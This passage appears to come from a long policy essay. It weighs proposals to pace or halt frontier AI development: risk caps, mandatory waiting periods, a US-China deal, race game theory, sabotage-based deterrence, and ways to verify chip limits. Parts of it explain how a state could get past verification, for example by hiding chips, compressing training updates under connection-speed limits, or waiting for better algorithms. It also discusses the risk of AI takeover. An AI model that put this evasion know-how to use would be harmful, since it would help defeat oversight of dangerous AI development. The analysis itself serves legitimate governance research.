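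Compute and waiting time are only proxies for danger. A government could instead have outside experts estimate the risk that each company was creating and set a maximum, such as a 1 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover per month. A company could then move faster if it found a safer method. But 1 percent a month is a frighteningly high limit. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of avoiding a takeover would be

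0.99^54 ≈ 0.58

which leaves a 42 percent chance of disaster. The AI Futures Project offered the limit only as an example, in which a race at full speed would carry a 75 percent risk. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

Risk estimates are also the easiest measure to manipulate. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and they might approve dangerous work. A hostile government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder under a rule based on a fixed share of compute. Westover adds that a limit based on risk estimates may take effect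 too late. It would be safer to test how well slowing down works before the danger is close.

The AI Futures Project had called risk limits its best guess at the ideal system, but said they needed preparation. Westover, writing on the group's blog in November, thinks there is no time for that. He would first make developers wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or restrict the compute they may spend on it, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment.

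Embedded evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but every other rule depends on someone who can check compliance. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and examine both the finished models and how they are trained. A company could undermine them by keeping sensitive discussions from them, favouring evaluators who cause little trouble, or limiting what they publish. As METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic showed, even honest evaluators may leave the public with little information.

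### How much delay the rules would buy

Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait are both short, but only one of them is merely symbolic. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how far each measure would postpone two milestones: a superhuman AI researcher, which can take over all AI research, and a "top-expert-dominating AI", which can do nearly all white-collar work.

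| Measure | Median delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Median delay to a top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate figure |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI research accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

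The late start achieves so little because everything else continues. Anthropic's researchers go on improving their methods, its older models go on helping them, and the postponed run will benefit from whatever they discover in the meantime. The company loses only the extra research that the new model would have done during those six weeks. Suppose the new model would make research g times as fast as the old one does. Holding it back for w days then delays later progress by roughly

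w × (1 − 1/g)

days. For a six-week delay and a model that speeds up research by 6 percent, this is 42 × (1 − 1/1.06), or about 2.4 days. The AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed, but this simple version gives a similar answer.

A permanent waiting period applies to every new model, including later ones that might speed up research enormously. A 14-day wait before using a model that would double the speed of research delays that research by seven days (14 × (1 − 1/2)). Four such waits in succession would delay it by four weeks.

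The figures in the table are uncertain, and are a better guide to which measures matter than to the exact number of days. They are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the estimate for the six-week delay is slightly too low. The figures for the longer wait assume that it covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous given what Amodei proposed. The 14-day figures assume that developers keep up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The group's August forecast also badly underestimated the acceleration that METR then found.

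Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of what Anthropic risks losing to its competitors. The delay also helps security, because the weights can't be stolen before they exist and Anthropic has six more weeks to prepare to protect them. However, it does almost nothing to postpone dangerous AI.

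A more serious gap in Amodei's proposed law is that it would delay development by less than he wants. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but the law's 60- to 90-day wait would postpone even the later milestone by about five months at most. The agency in charge would have to lengthen the wait considerably to reach his target. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping research on capabilities at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to arrange something more lasting.

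People also disagree about when to begin slowing down. If safety research becomes more productive as models improve, a year of delay is more useful late in the process than early. The AI Futures Project found that a fixed limit on compute causes most of its delay while models are still relatively weak, when extra time is less useful. Its staff agree that strict pacing should begin by the time a company has an automated coder, but in the summer they disagreed about whether to start immediately. Starting early gives regulators practice. It also makes later promises to slow down more credible, because a company that slows down now has shown that it will accept the disadvantages.

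### Plan A

Domestic rules can delay superintelligence for only a limited time while other countries continue developing AI. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published shortly before the employees' letter, describes a deal between the United States and China that postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both countries modify their data centres so that the chips can run finished models but cannot train new ones. Development then continues under limits on risk, and companies publish all their AI research, which makes secret work less rewarding and lets outsiders check claims about safety. Unused chips could enable a sudden race if the deal collapsed, so the plan also provides for destroying them.

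A ten-year delay would need to reduce the risk of extinction by 7.3 percentage points to break even, assuming that superintelligence would prevent all deaths and that nothing before it would prevent any. The true figure should be lower, since useful models would keep arriving under Plan A and could prevent some deaths during the delay. The required reduction is small for anyone who puts the risk of extinction from a full-speed race near 75 percent.

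Plan A would publish research into better methods, which creates a problem that MIRI's draft avoids by banning such research. Anyone with hidden chips could use the published methods, and those chips would become more powerful each year. Publication would make cheating by the large companies easier to detect, but it would also help anyone who stayed outside the deal.

Plan A also needs preparation that nobody has done. The AI Futures Project accepts that it would be harder for the United States and China to agree on auditors than for the United States to choose its own. Without the modified data centres, each country might have to switch off the large majority of its AI chips for a while, which is closer to halting development than slowing it.

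### Too weak

Nate Soares of MIRI, who reviewed the employees' letter clause by clause, welcomes its candour about automated research but calls the letter decent by the standards of 2024. He objects most to its mild tone. He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a statement by praising the commutes it might make possible. He also considers "pace" a weasel word, and would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

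Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but defends the word. He argues that many people would not have signed the letter if it had called for a stop, and that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree to prepare. This is a good defence of a letter meant to show broad support, but it is less convincing for a law, which has to specify how much slower development must be.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is harder on Amodei. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which its safety practices attract good recruits and competitors copy them to keep up. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's own practices are still "woefully inadequate". By staying at the front, the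 company encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and Amodei admits that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but doubts that domestic pacing can make the risk very small, though he thinks Amodei believes it can. He thinks that would take many years, which only an international agreement could provide. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as he could without losing. So the group that has done the most to work out how pacing would work considers it second best.

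### Too vague, or too costly

Other critics think pacing is too demanding or too poorly defined. Leicht thinks it is very easy to say that one wants to pace AI and much harder to defend any of the flawed ways of doing it. As long as the idea stays vague, opponents can accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that would never arrive. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, criticized the letter for specifying no intervention and offering lawmakers no conclusive evidence of the danger. He would start by improving the government's ability to monitor AI and by enforcing controls on chip exports.

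Mowshowitz thinks putting such details in the letter would have been a mistake. He supports both of Fist's suggestions but warns against stopping there, because diplomacy takes time. The complaint about vagueness has also weakened somewhat since July, because Larsen and Dean's proposal specifies what a company would log and how often it would report. They published it quickly, however, and are not very confident in any given detail.

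Amodei acknowledges that when Anthropic calls for regulation, critics accuse it of "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wants rules that will protect it from competitors. The timing of his November essay invites suspicion, since it appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and a rule that slows everyone down favours whoever is ahead. But some of what Amodei asks for would hurt his own company. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. The danger of capture is greatest if a government lets assessors decide case by case what counts as safe, and much smaller if it sets the same compute limit for every large developer.

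Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it bizarre to fear that a slowdown would become a permanent stop. She compares this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it, and she considers the harm from too much regulation minuscule compared with the harm from too little. Her comparison works best for people who already think AI is dangerous, and it will not persuade those who see AI as a normal technology, for whom years of slower progress would be a large loss with little benefit.

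When American officials consider slowing AI development, they worry most about losing ground to China. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

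## The case that competition makes a halt impossible

A lead in compute might let the United States slow down for a while, but that doesn't refute the view that nobody is in a position to stop. Some people who hold this view believe a technology will be developed once its ingredients exist, no matter who abstains. Others accept that a halt might be better for everyone, but argue that no company or country can risk halting while its rivals continue.

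### Whether technologies arrive regardless

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, hold the first view in its boldest form. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. (Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is not the Peter Barnett who co-wrote MIRI's draft.)

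Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain first ran their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Societies with no contact also developed similar technology and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigated fields, currency, tax officials and a professional army. AI seems to fit the pattern. The founders estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and GPT-4 followed in 2022.

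The founders argue that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They say nuclear power and human cloning don't contradict this, because coal and gas do the same job as nuclear power at a similar price and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

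The inventions are good evidence that one person's restraint makes little difference. If Hall had given up, Héroult would still have made aluminium cheap. They are much weaker evidence that a rule binding everyone would fail, because nobody was trying to stop either man. GPT-4 also needed a large data centre, which is much easier for inspectors to find than the woodshed where Hall worked. If GPT-4 arrived within two years of the chips it required, a limit on chips would probably have delayed it.

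Matthew Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay a technology, but not forgo it. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects total determinism and thinks people can also influence which technologies come first. A long enough delay would satisfy most supporters of a halt, because even if superintelligence is inevitable in the long run, it could arrive after people had learned to make it safe. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that eighty years, about as long as the world has lived with the atomic bomb, might well be enough.

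### Why nobody wants to stop alone

Suppose the head of an AI company thinks superintelligence might kill everyone. If she stops, her competitors carry on and hire her researchers. Superintelligence arrives a few months later than it would have, perhaps from a company that cares less about safety, and she no longer has any influence over it. She may therefore continue even though she would prefer everyone to stop. Her competitors may reason the same way, so the race could continue even if superintelligence isn't inevitable. According to MIRI's draft agreement, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him.

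A government could solve this problem for the companies it regulates by stopping all of them at once, but no authority can do the same for governments. Governments also have more to lose, since a rival with superintelligence might be able to disable their nuclear weapons.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how such a race affects safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

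A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

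s = µ / (e × n)

The more teams there are, the less each has to lose by taking risks, because it probably would not have won anyway. If µ is at least e × n, all teams choose complete safety.

Knowledge changes the result. A team that knows its own capability is low will gamble to make up for it. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader cuts its precautions when it sees a rival close behind. The authors' formulas give these risks of disaster for µ = 2:

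| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater rivalry, more teams and more knowledge all make disaster more likely in this setting. But when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is likely to be good enough not to need shortcuts.

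AI companies probably belong near the right-hand column, since they sell their models and publish test scores. They would learn even more about one another from inspections. This is a problem for anyone who wants a verified halt, but Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. They suggest merging teams, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. Their model supports the claim that competition makes AI more dangerous, but it can't show that a halt is impossible, because none of its teams can choose to halt.

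### A game in which both sides can halt

A simpler game adds that option. Two states each choose to halt or to race. If both halt, each gets 0. If one races alone, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gains an advantage. But if one or both race, a disaster occurs with probability p and lowers each state's payoff by 100. The table gives one state's expected payoff.

| | Its rival halts | Its rival races |
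|---|---|---|
| It halts | 0 | −10 − 100p |
| It races | 10 − 100p | −100p |

When both states have halted, a state gains by breaking the halt only if 10 − 100p is above zero, which means p is below 10 percent. If its rival is racing, the state does better by 10 if it races too, however large p is, because the danger exists either way and racing at least keeps the state from falling behind.

Below 10 percent, then, each state races whatever the other does, and both end up with −100p when they could have had 0. People who say competition rules out a halt have this situation in mind. Above 10 percent, both halting and both racing are stable outcomes, because neither state wants to change course alone.

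Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Let q be the probability that the rival halts. Halting always costs a state 10, either as a gain it gives up or as a loss it suffers. It avoids the disaster only if the rival halts as well. Halting is therefore the better choice when

100 × p × q > 10

or when p times q is above 10 percent. A government that puts the risk at 20 percent needs to be more than 50 percent sure of its rival. At a risk of 50 percent, 20 percent confidence is enough. At 11 percent, the government would have to be at least 91 percent sure, which is more than most treaties can offer.

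Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point without the algebra. They think people who expect a country to break a ban imagine leaders who see a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. Such leaders might well go ahead. Leaders who believed that disaster was almost certain would have no reason to, and in the game they would halt even if they thought their rival only slightly more than 10 percent likely to do the same. This reply works if world leaders come to share this view of the risk. To stop those who don't, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on threats from countries whose leaders do.

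The 10 percent threshold depends on the payoffs chosen for the game. If a disaster meant a loss of 1,000, the threshold would fall to 1 percent. If dominance by the rival were half as bad as the disaster, and racing alone brought a gain as large as the loss from that dominance, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. An official who considers Chinese control of superintelligence nearly as bad as extinction will therefore want to race at almost any level of risk.

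The game also assumes that both states agree about p. If one puts it at 50 percent and the other at 5 percent, the second will race, and the first, expecting this, will race too. A single government confident that the risk is low can therefore prevent a halt, unless others persuade it or change its payoff. A halt also becomes less likely with more players. Suppose a state that puts the risk at 50 percent will halt if it has one rival that is 70 percent likely to halt. If it instead has five such rivals acting independently, the chance that they all halt is 17 percent (0.7^5), and the state will race if the stakes are the same.

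Real states can also comply partly, for example by closing their largest training runs while continuing secret research into algorithms. A small violation may bring some of the advantage with little chance of discovery. But real states also choose more than once, so one can stop for a few months, see whether its rival follows, and start again if it doesn't. The risk of doing this depends on the size of its lead. The game also leaves out the benefit of the cures that both states lose by halting, which makes a halt look better than many people think it is.

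### How much an American halt would buy

In 2025, MIRI estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated about a year. The estimates are closer than they look, because the AI Futures Project also puts the present American lead at about four to eight months. It expects catching up to take longer than that because much of China's progress depends on copying.

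Some of this copying is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. That is usually much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. Chinese companies also use algorithms that Americans found first. If the United States stopped, they would have less to copy as they approached its best models. As a rough illustration, if copying accounts for half of their speed and then stops helping, they would need twelve months to close a six-month gap.

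Copying also weakens the case for racing to stay ahead. Faster American progress gives Chinese companies better models to learn from, and American companies can't yet protect their secrets from a determined state. If an American company built superhuman AI before it could protect those secrets, China might have it soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while rapidly improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead once AI becomes superhuman.

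Both estimates are rough, and even a year is only the low end of the extra time that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. After a year, the United States would have to resume or let China move ahead. The same lead also represents more progress as research speeds up. At twice the earlier pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace. American leaders could therefore risk stopping first for a few months to see whether China would follow, but that risk would grow each year.

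### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that doesn't trust its rival to halt might try to make racing pointless. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. When one state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. In the game above, a state could respond to a racing rival with sabotage instead of racing too.

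A worried government might escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. As a last resort, it could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with small attacks would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states already have the motive and means for such attacks, but that keeping the system stable would require governments to explain what they would attack, build data centres far from cities and develop ways to inspect each other's projects.

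MAIM targets only AI development that crosses a red line. Hendrycks's main example is a "recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated research. He expects this to take months and to be visible to foreign spies. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI objects that AI's share of research rises smoothly, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. The evidence from 2026 supports him. Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR couldn't be sure how much of the acceleration there came from AI, and a foreign intelligence service would have much less information.

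Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), worries that governments could either overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that the country was close to superintelligence. They might also miss a new algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A government that fears being attacked by mistake may decide to attack first.

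*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that deterrence often works without a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The paper also argues that these dangers come from the race itself. Governments will spy on each other and consider sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, so it is better to agree on some rules. This is a fair defence of talking about red lines, but it doesn't show that states would recognise a violation in time.

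Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, question whether the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts or races and is sabotaged, so it might as well race. In the game, racing alone is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to a state that puts the risk of disaster at 5 percent. If sabotage works nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves the state no worse off than halting, racing is still worth 0.5, while halting is worth 0. Sabotage would deter the state only if a failed race left it worse off than halting. If a ruined project also wasted an investment worth 5, for example, sabotage would deter the state once it worked more than half the time.

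Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres from sabotage, which would leave less for research. But Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state, because developers keep backups and can spread their chips over many sites. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other continually and both kept developing AI. If sabotage can't guarantee that a rival's project will fail, states have to threaten wider punishment too, which increases the danger of war.

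Better security would increase that danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone. According to Barnett and Scher, security has to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. They think such a system would carry a high risk of war. The system also conflicts with the security Anthropic hopes to gain from its training delay.

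In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend discouraging conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, which is nearly the opposite of leaving AI projects exposed. Greater resilience may reduce the temptation to strike first, but it would also remove much of the leverage that MAIM relies on to slow anyone down.

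MAIM also needs governments to take superintelligence seriously before it exists. Mowshowitz points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that each state must believe its rival takes superintelligence seriously and would risk a war over it. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely deterrence is to work if China sabotages an American lead. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then cause at least six months' delay by sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance of slowing AI by six months or more. The inputs are personal judgements, but they suggest that deterrence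 is a poor substitute for an agreement. That chance of delay is worth something, but it comes with some chance of a war between nuclear powers.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of those chips in data centres. Foreign governments could monitor these more easily than research, and would have more time to respond. He accepts that stopping AI so early would delay some of its benefits.

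## Whether limits on chips can be verified and would last

Most plans for a halt would limit chips, as Abecassis would, because few companies can make them and large numbers are hard to hide. Computing power is also easy to measure. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can examine operations per second, memory and the connections between devices.

A limit on chips could still fail. A country might hide some of its chips, or use the ones it has declared for banned work. Even if nobody cheated, better methods might eventually let a number of chips small enough to be legal do what once took a large data centre.

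### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country uses its declared chips as it claims, and that it has no undeclared ones. The paper covers only activities that take thousands of chips for several months. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so verifying compliance would also require detecting much smaller projects than the paper covers.

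| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipments | New chips that don't reach their declared site | Chips already smuggled; chips from undeclared factories | Ready, but poorly applied so far |
| Searching for existing chips | Large data centres | Small or well-disguised clusters | Ready for large sites |
| Inspecting companies | Banned projects; chips missing from the inventory | Sites that a government keeps closed | Ready, if governments allow it |
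| Network taps | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Undeclared clusters | Prototypes |
| Limits on connection speed | Nothing directly, but they slow ordinary training | Training that rarely exchanges data | Experiments and a prototype |
| Power meters and other sensors | Chips doing more work than the operator declared | Banned work with a plausible cover story | Needs development |
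| Features built into chips | What each chip is running | Older chips; hidden back doors | Some parts in use, but not secure against states |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and spies | Secret projects anywhere | Small, loyal teams | Ready, with unknown effectiveness |

**Counting chips.** AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes requiring the leading chip producers to hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would compare these with the chips in declared data centres, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for undeclared chips. Even if inspectors found 97 percent of a million H100s sold, the missing 30,000 could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in about nine hours. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored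 chips, however small their share. Barnett and colleagues at MIRI want international tracking to begin soon because it will only get harder.

**Inspecting companies.** The same AI Frontiers article argues that a slowdown needs no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Most of these companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep experiment logs. Inspectors could question staff and use AI to search the records. This would let them enforce rules that power meters couldn't check, such as a ban on AI systems doing research by themselves.

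Such inspections would expose trade secrets. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* replies that rival states can steal most of these secrets anyway, which is plausible but unlikely to comfort the companies. Classified work is a bigger obstacle. A LessWrong commenter on the article pointed out that inspectors would not get into a classified site, and that national security agencies would resist giving up an advantage. Inspections could therefore verify what well-known companies do, but each government would still wonder what the other's military laboratories were doing.

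*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes making inspections less intrusive by placing a tap on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The tap would compute a hash of the traffic, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would get only the hash, which reveals nothing about the company's models or customers. They could later demand the original data behind any hash, which the company would send to a secure facility. The facility would check the data and report only what both sides had agreed to disclose. The company couldn't substitute innocent data, because its hash would be different.

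Checking a small sample can expose a large violation. If inspectors check one job in a thousand at random, a company that runs 5,000 banned jobs escapes detection with probability

0.999^5000 ≈ 0.007

or less than 1 percent. A company that needs only a few banned jobs has much better odds.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how to add taps to existing data centres, in principle with off-the-shelf parts. The goal is to install them within weeks or months, at less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware. People or cameras would have to watch everyone who enters, and sensors would look for hidden radio or acoustic signals. The system would produce false alarms, since a cosmic ray or a software bug can make a hash fail to match. An agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every mismatch as cheating, but cheating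 would carry little risk if they accepted a bug as the explanation every time.

Two groups had built prototype network taps by 2026, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. A prototype is still far from a system that can withstand a hostile state. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists several open questions, including whether an optical signal needs amplifying after a tap splits it and whether factories could make enough taps in time. Taps also can't monitor clusters that inspectors don't know about, a problem that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* leaves to other work.

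**Telling training from inference.** A halt that leaves existing models in use depends on this distinction. During training, chips repeatedly exchange large updates to the model's weights. During inference, most of what leaves a rack of chips is text, which takes up very little space. Inspectors could therefore limit how fast data moves between racks. Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes per second and the model has a trillion weights, each needing one byte per update. Sending one update would take

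10^12 / 10^7 = 100,000 seconds

or about 28 hours, and training takes many thousands of updates. MIRI's experiments with real AI chips, described in *De-risking Interconnect Limits*, found that limits on connection speed do separate training from inference.

A determined cheat could send updates less often and compress them. If compression made each update a hundred times smaller, sending it would take 17 minutes. Racks that trained for five minutes between updates would run at just under a quarter of their normal speed, which might still be fast enough.

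Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is ordinary inference. A country could run the attempts on monitored chips and use the results to train a model on a smaller hidden cluster. The attempts might be sent out of the building as text, well within the speed limit. To detect this, inspectors would need to know what tasks the model was attempting and where the results went.

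Power meters could show whether a data centre was running more computation than its operator had declared. Inspectors would then rerun part of the declared computation to check that it was genuine, but they still need better ways to detect data and code that a dishonest operator has designed to pass this check.

Features built into the chips could reveal more. Some are already common in cybersecurity, such as secure boot, which checks a chip's software when it starts. But Chinese officials would have to trust that an American designer had left no back door, and checking a finished chip against its design is still a research problem. Owners of existing chips could also decline to install new monitoring software if inspectors didn't know where the chips were.

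Whistleblowing and interviews need the least preparation of the verification methods, and they can reveal hidden sites that monitoring devices don't cover. Their value depends on how many people know the secret. If each member of a secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project of 200 people has an 87 percent chance of being exposed that year, and a project of 20 has an 18 percent chance. A state that chose its staff carefully would have a lower chance of exposure. Automated research also makes secrecy easier, because AI can replace many of the people who might talk.

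Baker and colleagues found that measures relying on people could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. They thought a cheat could probably get around taps, sensors and chip features until researchers made substantial progress. The 2026 prototypes are part of that progress, but *If you can't trust, then verify* still describes taps as a proposal, many parts of which need extensive work. A halt that began now would have to rely mainly on chip records, inspectors and informants.

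### How a fixed limit wears out

Perfect inspections would not stop people from finding ways to train models with less compute. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's draft assumes, a model at its 10^24 FLOP limit would slip below its 10^22 monitoring line in 4.2 years. More generally, if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, this takes

t = log(100) / log(g)

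years.

Governments could lower the limits, but they would soon be unable to lower them further. The 16 unmonitored H100s allowed by the draft would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, assuming 8-bit precision and half utilisation. As methods improve threefold a year, the limit would have to fall to about five H100s after one year, and to one after two and a half, to keep a cheat from doing more with unmonitored chips.

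A cheat could also simply wait for better methods. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would keep 16 H100s busy for 200 years. If the cheat waits t years before starting, the total time is

t + 200 / g^t

At g = 3, the cheat's best plan is to wait 4.9 years and then train for 11 months. The cheat would have the model after 5.8 years without ever owning more chips than the draft leaves unmonitored. This assumes that the better methods also work on such a small cluster.

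### How fast methods improve

These calculations depend heavily on g, which researchers have found hard to measure. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with two similar numbers: Amodei's figure of about fourfold a year, and about threefold from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which infers it from the falling price of running open models. The agreement is weak evidence, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the other two measure different things, Ho's progress in training models and the 2025 paper's progress in running them.

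Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. Depending on how the results are averaged, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year. The author expects a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. In comments, the author accepts that leaving out private models is a weakness, but expects it to make the estimate too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 per year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

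The higher figures partly measure how quickly a developer can copy others. Better data seems to explain much of the improvement, and some of that data comes from stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. A halt would leave today's models available as teachers but would prevent anyone from training stronger ones. Developers who cheated might therefore catch up with today's best models very quickly, then improve much more slowly.

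The lower figures may be misleading for a different reason. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various improvements. Most helped only a little, and combining them helped less than multiplying their separate gains would suggest. The big exception was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. At 10^15 FLOP, a transformer was about six times as efficient as an LSTM, and the gap widened as compute grew. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the progress they could account for (measured on a logarithmic scale) to this switch and to a better way of balancing model size against data, both of which matter more in larger training runs.

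If the gains from new algorithms depend on scale, much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions came from using a few inventions at larger scales. A cap on compute would then slow the improvement of methods as well as the growth of training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Most of that slower progress came from the transformer.

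| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Years until 10^24 FLOP becomes 10^22 | Years until the unmonitored limit must be one H100 | Years until 16 H100s could match a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
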